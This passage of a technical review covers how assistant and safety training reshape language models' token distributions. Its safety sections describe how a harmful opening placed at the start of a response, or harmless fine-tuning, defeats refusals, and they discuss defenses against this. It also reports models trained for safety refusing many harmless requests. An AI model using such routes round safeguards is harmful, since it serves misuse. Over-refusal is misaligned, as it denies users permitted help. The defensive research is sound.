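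These reductions multiply over a response. Halving the branching factor at each of 50 steps divides the effective number of responses by 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. This is compatible with the rank results because the base model's most likely token can stay the most likely while the alternatives lose most of their probability. Assistant training therefore moves a lot of probability even though it changes token ranks little at most positions.

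Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, measured the branching factor on newer models, with 100 prompts per task and 100 responses per prompt. Each cell gives the value for the base model and then for the assistant:

| Task | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1.23 → 1.16 | 5.31 → 1.51 | 4.98 → 1.15 |
| Coding | 2.08 → 1.21 | 4.96 → 1.27 | 3.24 → 1.04 |
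| Sentence completion | 4.20 → 1.55 | 7.80 → 2.53 | 9.49 → 1.71 |
| Stories | 4.03 → 2.11 | 8.24 → 3.07 | 8.68 → 2.16 |

Eight of the twelve reductions in branching factor are twofold to fivefold. Qwen3 barely changed on maths, where its base model's branching factor was already only 1.23, so the size of the reduction depends partly on how low the base model started.

Assistants also tend to write longer answers, which a per-token average does not capture. Cheng and colleagues therefore measured the total entropy of a response, including the uncertainty about when it will end. Total entropy fell for every model on maths, coding and sentence completion. For stories, it rose by 29% in Gemma 3 and stayed about the same in Qwen3. The range of possible stories did not shrink in these two models because the assistants' stories were longer, even though they had fewer options for each token.

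The branching factor may also explain why the base model and the assistant converge along a response. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls along the response in base models too, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When they replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens and let it continue, the branching factor jumped and then fell again, in base and aligned models alike. A model's own text thus narrows what comes next, although alignment lowers the branching factor overall and makes its early fall steeper. Some of the convergence in the 2023 experiment may therefore have little to do with alignment, because late in an answer there is often only one sensible next token, and both models will choose it.

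A few words from an assistant model can start this narrowing in a base model. Yang and colleagues repeated the nudging procedure with Llama 3 70B as the base model and the 8B assistant supplying words. Most insertions came early in the response, and the branching factor fell quickly after them. Yang and colleagues suggest that alignment mostly steers a model towards narrow continuations that the base model already contained. This explanation fits the benchmark results from nudging, but the evidence comes from one pair of models and two datasets.

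Models differ in which training stage narrows their output most. In OLMo-2 7B, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor for stories by 42.3%, compared with 20.5% for DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the 13B version, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for fine-tuning.

The training data may matter more than the training method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared how much the meaning of sampled answers varied in two versions of Olmo 3 7B. The Think version, fine-tuned on reasoning from two other models, lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning and another 4% during DPO. The Instruct version, trained on a broader mix of data, lost 38% and 23%. Both kept a little over a third of the base model's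 variety. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model.

Sampling settings can hide the difference between a base model and an assistant. At $T = 0.6$, on science and maths questions from MMLU, Yang and colleagues measured a branching factor of 1.31 for the Llama 3 70B base model and 1.28 for its assistant version. A tester comparing these averages would see almost no difference, even though the gap would compound to about a hundredfold over 200 tokens.

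When Yang and colleagues loosened the sampling settings by raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and removing the top-p cut, the base model's accuracy fell from 78% to 63.5%, while the assistant's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. They conclude that alignment makes models insensitive to such settings, with changes typically below 10%. But in their own results, the Llama 3.1 8B assistant's accuracy fell from 63% to 50.5%, a relative drop of about 20%, so its less likely tokens still held enough probability to make many answers wrong.

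### What the lost variety contained

A narrower distribution is not necessarily a loss, because many of a base model's responses are useless. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that alignment mostly removes poor responses and combines the good ones into longer answers. They drew five responses per question from Llama 2 7B and from its chat version, using 434 questions on controversial topics and 50 other open-ended questions. On the controversial questions, the average word overlap between two responses to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36 after alignment, and responses became about eleven times as long.

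GPT-4 then rated how helpful each base response was and how much of its content the chat model's response covered. Base responses with content that the chat model left out were mostly unhelpful, such as a block of code in reply to an ordinary question. The chat model also more often presented both sides within a single answer, while the base model usually argued either yes or no, so its range of opinions only appeared across several answers.

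This is reasonable evidence about typical responses from small models. But Lake and colleagues tested no models above 7B parameters, and five samples at a temperature of 0.5 would almost never include a rare answer. Their result therefore does not show whether alignment removed such answers or only made them less likely.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) supports the quality-control explanation with a measure that counts variety only among valid outputs. On this measure, every kind of post-training increased variety over the base model. Models trained on preferences repeated themselves more within their valid outputs than models with only supervised fine-tuning, but they produced enough extra valid outputs to offset the repetition.

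Karouzos and colleagues tested the explanation more directly on tasks with checkable answers. They drew 16 responses per prompt and compared the variety among all of them with the variety among the correct ones. If training had only removed errors, the correct responses would be as varied as before. The share of the lost variety that was also missing among correct responses was:

| Task | Loss that remains among correct responses |
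|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% |
| Three sets of maths problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

Quality control therefore explains nearly all of the narrowing on HumanEval but only a small part of it on IFEval. The method doesn't work for questions without a correct answer, where the loss of variety can be large. On PRISM, which covers contested topics, the Think version of Olmo 3 lost 78% of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine which points of view had disappeared.

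## Safety training and the first few tokens of a response

Safety training is the part of alignment training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In the models where researchers first measured its effect token by token, it changed the output distribution a lot at the start of a response and much less later on. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. "Shallow" here refers to position in the response. The main questions are why training produces this pattern and whether other training can have a larger effect on later tokens.

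### Divergence along a harmful answer

Qi and colleagues used HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. A safety-trained model refuses almost all of them, so its own responses contain very little harmful text on which to compare it with its base model. They therefore took harmful answers from a third model, a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that no longer refused, and had two pairs of models score them: Llama-2-7B with its chat version, and Gemma-7B with its assistant version. At each position $k$, both models in a pair read the same request $x$ and the same first $k-1$ tokens of the answer $y$. The measure is the average KL divergence between their next-token distributions:

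$$D_k = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}),\, P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)\Big]$$

In both pairs, $D_k$ was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Before the answer begins, the aligned model, unlike the base model, puts most of its probability on a refusal. Once part of the harmful answer is in place, the two models assign similar probabilities to what comes next. The safety of such models therefore often fails once a response starts with something other than a refusal.

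The curve alone would be weaker evidence, because base models and assistants also converge as ordinary answers go on. Some of the fall in $D_k$ is therefore probably unrelated to safety.

A low divergence at each position can add up to a large difference in behaviour. Suppose the aligned model has a 1% chance of breaking off to refuse at every position in a harmful answer, and the base model has a 0.01% chance. The KL divergence is only about 0.04 per position. But over 100 tokens, the aligned model has a 63% chance of breaking off, compared with 1% for the base model. A flat, low curve therefore doesn't rule out recovery later in the answer, so a tester has to check what the model writes.

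### How much an opening phrase does

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the 330 requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's assistant version began 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues then gave the base models, which had no safety training, a refusal phrase as the start of their response and let them continue. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The results for three of the five phrases were:

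| Opening | Llama-2-7B base, harmful | Gemma-7B base, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Across all five phrases, the base models' rates of harmful answers ranged from 2.1% to 16.4% for Llama and from 1.0% to 14.1% for Gemma. The aligned versions, without any added opening, gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests, respectively. With the most effective phrases, the base models were therefore about as safe as the aligned ones on this test, presumably because text that follows a refusal rarely complies with the request. The strict threshold may make the base models look slightly safer than they are, since a response rated 4 counted as safe.

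This experiment shows that training could take a shortcut by making one short phrase more likely. Another experiment gives better evidence that Llama's refusals actually depend on the first few tokens. Fine-tuning on a harmless task can weaken refusals. After Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. They repeated the training with a penalty for moving away from the original distribution, much stronger on the first five tokens than on the rest. The rate then rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. Training on database queries gave a similar result, with harmful answers at 15.4% without the penalty and 3.2% with it. Gemma's results are less informative because its rate barely rose on these tasks even without the penalty.

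### Why training stops near the start

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the texts that models train on. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate refusals that people have written, and people don't naturally write a response that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning from feedback, the reward depends on the model's own responses. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, training has almost no chance to penalise what would follow a harmful opening.

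In the extreme case, training could bring a harmful answer's probability close to zero by suppressing only its first token. Given that token, the rest of the answer would be as likely as before.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain the pattern by how predictable a refusal becomes once it has begun. If the correct next token has probability $p_r$, the derivative of the supervised fine-tuning loss with respect to its logit is $p_r - 1$, so training pushes the logit up less when the token is already likely. The derivative has magnitude 0.98 if the base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.02, but only 0.01 for a later token with a probability of 0.99.

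Their main assumption, which they call autoregressive consistency, is that for any small $\varepsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model gives every correct next token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. They apply this to both the refusals and the harmful answers in the training data. If $C$ is an upper limit on how strongly the weights $\theta$ affect the logits, then after $t_c$

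$$\big\lVert \nabla_\theta\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t}) \big\rVert < C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the right-hand side is about $0.14\,C$, so a small change in the weights hardly affects the later distributions. Lyu and colleagues extend this from one training step to many and prove that the later distributions stay close to those of the base model. The theorem covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO but not reinforcement learning with a reward model. It also assumes that the gradients and their rates of change are bounded, and it requires a smaller learning rate as the number of steps grows. These conditions effectively limit the total distance that the weights can move.

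Real models meet the main assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues scored 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers with the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but they describe the later values as around 0.5, not close to 1. They present these values as support for a softer version of the assumption. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the bound is $C$, which holds at any position regardless of the probabilities, so the theorem does not constrain a typical late token in these models. The argument could still be right for the many late tokens that are nearly certain, because an average of 0.5 can include both those and a few positions where several tokens are plausible.

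An earlier paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), attributes the concentration in early tokens to the training objective. Early tokens are part of the context for all later predictions, so the parameters behind them receive gradient from more terms of the loss. This would apply to any training text, predictable or not.

**The logit formula.** Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, start from an alignment score $S$, the probability that a model's response to a random prompt is acceptable. They derive how $S$ changes when training makes a small change $\Delta z$ to the logits:

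$$\Delta S \approx \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{l} \sum_{y_{<l}} P(y_{<l} \mid x)\; a(1-a)\; (p^+ - p^-)^{\top} \Delta z_l$$

Here $P(y_{<l} \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes the partial response $y_{<l}$, and $a$ is the probability that a response with this beginning ends up acceptable. The vectors $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the next-token distributions among responses that end up acceptable and unacceptable.

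The factor $P(y_{<l} \mid x)$ expresses the argument about rewards mathematically. If a model opens harmfully once in 1,000 responses, a change in what it writes after that opening affects the score only a thousandth as much as it would if the model always opened that way. Training that improves the average response therefore provides only a weak signal to change such continuations.

The factor $a(1-a)$ is largest when $a$ is 0.5. The Llama-2-7B base model gave acceptable answers to 31.4% of the harmful requests when no opening was supplied, and to 97.9% when its response was started with "I apologize, but I cannot". If we treat these averages as values of $a$ for a single prompt, $a(1-a)$ falls from 0.215 to 0.021. Once the refusal has begun, a change to the logits therefore has about a tenth of its previous effect on the score, other things being equal.

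Huang and colleagues connect the formula to shallow alignment only through the first factor, noting that shorter beginnings are more probable. Any single beginning does become less probable as it is extended, but the number of possible beginnings grows with length, and the probabilities of all beginnings of a given length still add up to one. The formula therefore favours early tokens when they determine the outcome, not simply because they come first.

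The formula holds only for small changes. To apply it to fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues also assume that training on one text keeps affecting the logits for other texts in roughly the same relative pattern. Earlier experiments support this assumption for short fine-tuning runs on base models, but it is less certain for the long, multi-stage training of a commercial assistant. Their own experiments mainly concern how later fine-tuning reverses alignment, so they do not test the account of token positions.

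### Training a model to recover

If the cause is missing training text, adding that text should help. Qi and colleagues built "safety recovery examples", which contain a harmful request, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. The model learns to produce only the refusal. In half the examples $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples. To keep its other behaviour stable, they also included its own earlier answers to harmless instructions in the training data.

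They then repeated the measurement on the 330 harmful answers. The divergence from the base model was now much higher at later tokens. KL(aligned, base) is a suitable check because the base model assigns a very low probability to a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer. The effect also held on new text, since the training requests did not overlap with the test requests and the harmful answers came from a different model.

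The behavioural results agree with the curve. When the first 5 to 40 tokens of a response were already harmful, the share of responses that ended up harmful fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. On two other kinds of adversarial test, the share fell from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model's usefulness fell only slightly, from a 51.8% win rate against a reference model to 49.5%.

A later experiment by Lyu and colleagues makes it unlikely that part of this gain came simply from more safety training. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra training on ordinary refusals, and it still produced harmful text in 75% to 84% of cases when the response had begun harmfully. With recovery examples, the figure rose with the length of the harmful beginning, from 3.8% at 25 tokens to 20.9% at 100. The training examples contained 50 harmful tokens, so the protection weakened beyond the depth that the model had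 trained on. Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is an incomplete goal, partly for this reason and partly because a response can turn harmful at any point, even after a long refusal.

Training on recovery examples uses the same next-token objective as ordinary fine-tuning, yet it changes the model's predictions at later positions, so the objective alone cannot explain shallow alignment. The gradient argument fits this result better, because the model gives a refusal after harmful text a very low probability, which produces a large gradient wherever the refusal occurs.

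### Deeper safety or a different format

If the divergence stays high along the whole response, safety training may have reached beyond the first few tokens, or the model may now write its answers in a different format. These explanations are hard to separate in *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studies reasoning models, models that write out their thinking before they answer. *SAVeR²* trains them by reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for assessing the request's safety in the reasoning, avoiding harmful content, keeping the reasoning and answer consistent, and offering useful advice. After this training, KL(aligned, base) stayed high along the response on safety data and low on general data.

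Sun and colleagues read this as a deep and persistent change. The low curve on general data shows that the training didn't change everything the models write. But before the reinforcement learning, a short round of fine-tuning on 100 examples taught the models to follow a fixed routine: assess the request, identify the intent, give reasons, refuse and suggest an alternative. A model that follows this routine will differ from its base model throughout its response to a harmful request, even if its decision to refuse depends on a few tokens. Sun and colleagues also do not specify which model wrote the scored responses, and a high divergence would suggest some resistance to continuing harmful answers only if the scored responses were harmful.

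Their behavioural tests are more informative. One benchmark scores the safety of the final answer separately from the quality of the safety reasoning. For the 7B model, the results were:

| Training | Safe final answers | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.8% | 24.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with one overall safety reward | 98.8% | 27.3% |
| SAVeR² | 98.9% | 77.9% |

The last two models refuse about equally well but reason very differently, and a test of final answers alone would miss that difference. But the training directly rewarded explicit safety assessments, so the higher reasoning score could also partly reflect a learned format. A learned format does not as easily explain the results on adversarial prompts, where SAVeR² responded safely to 97.3% of prompts on average, compared with 86.7% to 93.7% for three other methods.

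Part of the change was also a general increase in caution, which extended to harmless requests. The version of the 7B model used for the main safety results refused 47.7% of harmless requests across three tests, up from 4.7% before training. Adding harmless requests to the training data reduced this to 22.3%, while the average safety score fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) separates the effects of format from those of safety training more cleanly. Its models write an assessment, commit to a decision, and then reply. One version had safety training, and another used the same format without it. Both diverged sharply from the base model at the first token and stayed apart throughout, because the base model starts answering immediately. A comparison with the base model alone would have made even the version without safety training look deeply aligned.

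Comparing the two versions with each other largely cancelled out the effect of the format. The divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Replacing the decision with its opposite changed the safety of the reply in both directions, which is good evidence that the peak marks the point that controls the reply. A similar comparison using a model with the SAVeR² format but not its safety rewards would show how much of that method's sustained divergence comes from safety.

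Another option is to measure whether harmful tokens in particular have become less likely. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) scores unsafe responses with the unaligned and the aligned model and takes the difference in log-probability for each token:

$$\delta(t) = \ln P_{\text{unaligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Unlike KL divergence, $\delta(t)$ has a sign, and a positive value means that training has suppressed the unsafe token. On average over 200 responses, training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens more than the baseline method did at virtually every position up to 128. The resulting model also did better when a response had begun harmfully. A change of format can also lower the probability of these tokens, so the measure narrows down the possible explanations but leaves more than one.

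### Strong results from early corrections

Training can make a model more robust without spreading its effect over the whole response. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and instruct it to refuse. The student model answers harmful requests without that instruction, and training moves its distribution towards the teacher's at every token of its own answer. For harmless requests, they instruct the teacher to be helpful instead.

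Fu and colleagues scored 500 responses that the untreated Qwen3 0.6B model had written to harmful prompts, to see where the teacher's corrections fell. The divergence between teacher and model peaked within the first 10 tokens and had faded after about 30. It was especially high at words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Here" and "Sure", and at formatting marks. In this comparison, low divergence after training is a good sign because it means the model has learned to match the safer teacher.

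The method did best on responses that had begun harmfully, which is where shallow alignment usually fails. The comparison method fine-tuned each model on a fixed set of its own safe responses. The average share of harmful results was:

| Model | Before training | Fixed safe responses | On-policy self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.2% | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 37.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
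| Qwen3 8B | 13.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 53.2% | 14.3% | 3.6% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 26.6% | 8.2% | 0.4% |

This is probably because the students' own answers contained many harmful openings. Qwen3 0.6B initially gave harmful answers to 83% of the requests in one benchmark, so the teacher could often correct it after a bad start. The earlier explanation, that a model's own responses rarely contain such openings, applies to models that already refuse reliably.

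Self-distillation did worse than the comparison method on three of the five models against attackers that revise their prompts after seeing the model's answers. In one test, it also made Qwen3 1.7B refuse 20.8% of harmless requests, compared with 7.6% for the comparison method. *SafeSteer* (2026) narrows the correction further by calculating the KL loss only over a small set of safety-related tokens in the vocabulary, to leave the rest of the distribution alone.

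A network can still encode information about harm late in a harmful answer, even when divergence is low and the information has little visible effect on the next token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn at points partway through responses and examined the network's internal state there. A linear classifier could distinguish harmful text from harmless text more easily as the responses grew longer, although the state at the last generated token remained hard to classify. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also points out that a refusal that depends on a few tokens or components does not show that all of a model's safety is an added filter.

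## Whether a small shift in probabilities means a superficial change

The superficial alignment hypothesis comes from the LIMA ("less is more for alignment") paper by Zhou and colleagues (2023). As Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, the hypothesis is that a model gains nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use in conversations with people.

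Zhou and colleagues based this on how little data it seemed to take to train a good assistant. They fine-tuned the base model LLaMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human judges rated the fine-tuned model's responses as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, according to an expert's answer reproduced in *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper on AI-written literature reviews.

Lin and colleagues found that only 5% to 8% of an assistant's tokens fell outside the base model's top three predictions, and most of those were matters of style. This doesn't show that the assistant had learned little, because token counts measure only how many positions training changed. "Superficial" can also mean that training added little information to the model or gave it no new ability, and token counts don't measure either.

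A small change in probabilities can also have a large effect on performance. Suppose a maths solution has 20 forks where a wrong token ruins it, and the base model picks a good token with probability 0.88 at each. With plain sampling at $T = 1$, it solves the problem 8% of the time (0.88<sup>20</sup>). If training raises the probability at each fork to 0.96, the success rate rises to 44%. Yet the JS divergence at each fork is only about 0.01, no token changes rank, and the rest of the solution need not change.

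### Reinforcement learning that leaves most positions alone

The strongest evidence against inferring a superficial change from a small shift in probabilities comes from the Qwen team's *Sparse but Critical*, which compares the base model Qwen2.5 32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems. Each model wrote 32 responses to each problem from AIME, an American school maths competition with 30 problems a year.

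The training methods belong to a family called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of responses to one problem, and a program checks the final answers. Each response $i$ then gets a score, called its advantage, that compares its reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

If 2 of 16 responses are correct, each correct response has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.38. Training makes the tokens in responses with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the other responses less likely. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the reward does not distinguish the steps that mattered from those that didn't.

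SimpleRL, one of the two training recipes, keeps the model close to its starting point. DAPO, the other, drops the penalty for moving away from the base model and allows larger increases for unlikely tokens. The results were:

| | Base model | SimpleRL | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions with near-zero JS divergence from the base model | – | over 98% | over 83% |
| Accuracy on AIME 2024 | 8.2% | 25.5% | 44.8% |
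| Accuracy on AIME 2025 | about 5% | 12.7% | 32% |

SimpleRL tripled the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 while leaving more than 98% of positions almost unchanged. Judging the training by the share of changed positions would badly underestimate its effect.

The gains probably came from positions where the base model was less sure or preferred a different token, rather than from many tiny improvements like those in the example with 20 forks. Meng and colleagues sampled with a top-p cut at 0.7, so a token with probability 0.88 would always be chosen, before and after training.

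At the positions that changed (JS divergence above 0.1), training mostly promoted tokens that were already likely under the base model. The new top token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases it was already first, and only its probability had changed. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

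This is partly because training can reward a token only if the model samples it. If a token has a probability of 0.001 at some position, the chance that it appears there in at least one of 16 responses is at most 1.6%, so reinforcement learning can rarely promote it. Meng and colleagues caution that the rare promotions may still matter, since the stronger DAPO model had more of them.

The changed tokens also don't form a recognisable vocabulary. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at highly divergent positions, but the two models hardly differed at most of its occurrences. So although a list of shifted words worked fairly well for spotting an assistant's polite openings, it would be little help in working out what the model learned from this training.

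### Swapping tokens between the two models

A small set of changed positions could be responsible for the higher accuracy, or it could be a side effect. To find out, Meng and colleagues let one model write the solution and compared both models' distributions at every step. Where the JS divergence exceeded a threshold, they drew the next token from the other model, then let the first one continue. They also varied the maximum number of swaps per response. Once a response reached that limit, the first model finished it alone.

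The table shows roughly how many swaps it took to reach the other model's accuracy. It leaves out swaps where both models would have produced the same token.

| Test and training | Direction of swap | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Trained tokens into base text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% |
| | Base tokens into trained text | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
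| AIME 2024, DAPO | Trained tokens into base text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% |
| | Base tokens into trained text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Trained tokens into base text | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% → over 14% |
| | Base tokens into trained text | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% → under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Trained tokens into base text | 230 (6.5%) | 5% → over 33% |
| | Base tokens into trained text | 181 (9.9%) | 32% → under 4.5% |

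Swapping 3.9% of tokens was enough to recover the whole SimpleRL gain on AIME 2024, and swapping 5% was enough to erase it. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, and even the first few had a measurable effect. Most of the base tokens that ruined solutions looked reasonable to a human reader.

Some of the recovery is built into the design. If the base model takes a token from the trained model wherever the two clearly disagree, the mixture will behave much like the trained model. Meng and colleagues prove a version of this for a switch based on KL divergence. With a threshold of $\varepsilon$ and an average of $N$ positions left alone,

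$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{mixture}, \text{trained}) \le \varepsilon N$$

for whole responses. The guarantee is weak in practice, since a threshold of 0.03 and 950 untouched positions allow a divergence of 28.5 nats, but the true value is probably far lower because the models nearly agree at most positions. The more informative result is therefore how few swaps it took.

In the opposite experiment, tokens from the base model lowered the trained models' accuracy on AIME 2025 to slightly below the base model's own. Some of the drop may therefore come from interrupting one model's reasoning with another's, as well as from losing what training had taught.

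These experiments are good evidence that the gains depend on a small number of token choices, but much weaker evidence that the model learned little. The base model received only 38 new tokens per response, but the trained model read the whole solution at every step, and comparing the two models determined where to intervene. A chess player who gets a master's advice on four moves in every hundred might win many more games, but that wouldn't mean the master knew little.

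The results also leave open whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model never could. The base model wrote most of each successful solution, which suggests that it already had many of the necessary skills. Meng and colleagues describe the training as steering the model towards solutions that it could already reach. Testing that claim would require checking whether the base model finds the same solutions unaided when given many more attempts.

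Another experiment in the same study is weaker evidence for the importance of these positions than it appears. Meng and colleagues retrained a 7B model with DAPO, giving extra weight to tokens whose distributions were changing quickly. Average accuracy on three competition tests rose from 42.5% to 45.1%. Giving extra weight to the tokens that were changing least raised it almost as much, to 44.9%, so the gain cannot be attributed to focusing on the fast-changing tokens.

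### Supervised and reinforcement training compared

Some fine-tuning causes larger shifts. Meng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 32B by supervised fine-tuning on 42,000 worked solutions from a public collection of another model's reasoning. This changed many more positions than DAPO did, and the divergence stayed higher throughout the response. The new top tokens were also more often ones to which the base model had assigned low probability.

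The same contrast appeared in the weights. With the same amount of data and number of steps, reinforcement learning moved the weights of two Qwen models by about 0.3% of the weights' average size, while supervised fine-tuning moved them by 0.7% in the 32B model and 1.9% in a 7B model.

A likely reason is the source of the training text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate every token of a solution from another source, including wording it would rarely produce. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own responses, which mostly consist of tokens it already finds likely. The rank changes that Huan and colleagues measured after the two kinds of training are consistent with this explanation.

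A comparison on reasoning data made from computer code gives a similar picture. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, took problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and rewrote them as everyday word problems. They ran the accepted programs to get correct answers and intermediate steps, and had a model turn those steps into written reasoning. Using Lin and colleagues' base-rank method, they then compared models trained on this material with their base model:

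| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning shifted 5.5% of tokens, close to the 5% to 8% for assistant training and the 5.6% for further training on medicine. These shares are similar even though the training content was very different, whereas changing the training method cut the share by a factor of more than 25. The share seems to depend more on how a model was trained than on what it learned, although the models and test questions also differed between these studies.

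Zhang and colleagues interpret the shifted words as a sign that supervised fine-tuning learned the surface style of the data, while GRPO improved the reasoning itself. After supervised fine-tuning, the shifted words included "requested", "allowed" and "grid". After GRPO they included "count", "sum" and "operation". This is weak evidence, because "algorithm" and "sequence" were also among the first group and are hardly matters of style. The accuracy results do not show a clear division either:

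| Model | AIME: before / supervised / GRPO | Six reasoning tests: before / supervised / GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 15.6 / 16.7 / 28.3 | 58.9 / 61.6 / 62.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 23.3 / 31.7 / 26.7 | 60.2 / 61.7 / 63.8 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 16.7 / 26.7 / 23.3 | 47.6 / 51.2 / 50.2 |

GRPO did better on the wider set of reasoning tests for two of the three models, but supervised fine-tuning did better on AIME for two of them. A five-point difference on AIME is only a few problems, so the ranking of the two methods doesn't mean much. But scores clearly didn't rise or fall consistently with the number of shifted positions.

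**Wrong examples before reinforcement learning.** The two methods may also contribute different things when developers use them in sequence, which is common. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, first fine-tuned a small base model, OLMo-2 1B, on school maths solutions from GSM8K and then applied GRPO. In some versions they deliberately put errors into the solutions. In others they used only a handful of three-line examples with the right layout and a meaningless sum, such as 655 + 115 = 26. The scores count a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts is correct:

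| Supervised fine-tuning | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 60.7% |
| Eight short examples with correct sums | 60.9% |
| Eight short examples with wrong sums | 69.3% |

Before GRPO, training only on corrupted solutions had lowered average accuracy to 13.8%, compared with 43.6% after training on correct ones. After GRPO, the two models' averages were within half a point of each other. Misra and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning supplies the form of an answer and reinforcement learning finds the reasoning.

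This is good support for the superficial alignment hypothesis at the supervised stage, because eight wrong sums can't have taught the model arithmetic. It is less clear that wrong examples work better than correct ones. With eight examples the gap was more than eight points, but at most other sample sizes the two kinds gave similar results, so the gap may be due to chance differences between training runs. The experiment also covers only one small model and one set of school maths problems.

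### Gains from more examples

LIMA's 1,000 examples suggest another test. If fine-tuning only teaches a format, performance should stop improving after a small number of examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps. In each case, the score $P$ grew roughly as a power of the number of examples $D$:

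$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Under this formula, every doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor, $2^{1/b}$. If $b$ were 5, each doubling would raise the score by 15%. This cannot continue forever because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the models had not plateaued within the range tested.

Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers of Llama 3 models by type of error. Most of the improvement in formatting came within the first 100 training examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the number of examples grew to the full training set. So the superficial alignment hypothesis seems to describe well how the models learned a format, but not how their reasoning and arithmetic improved.

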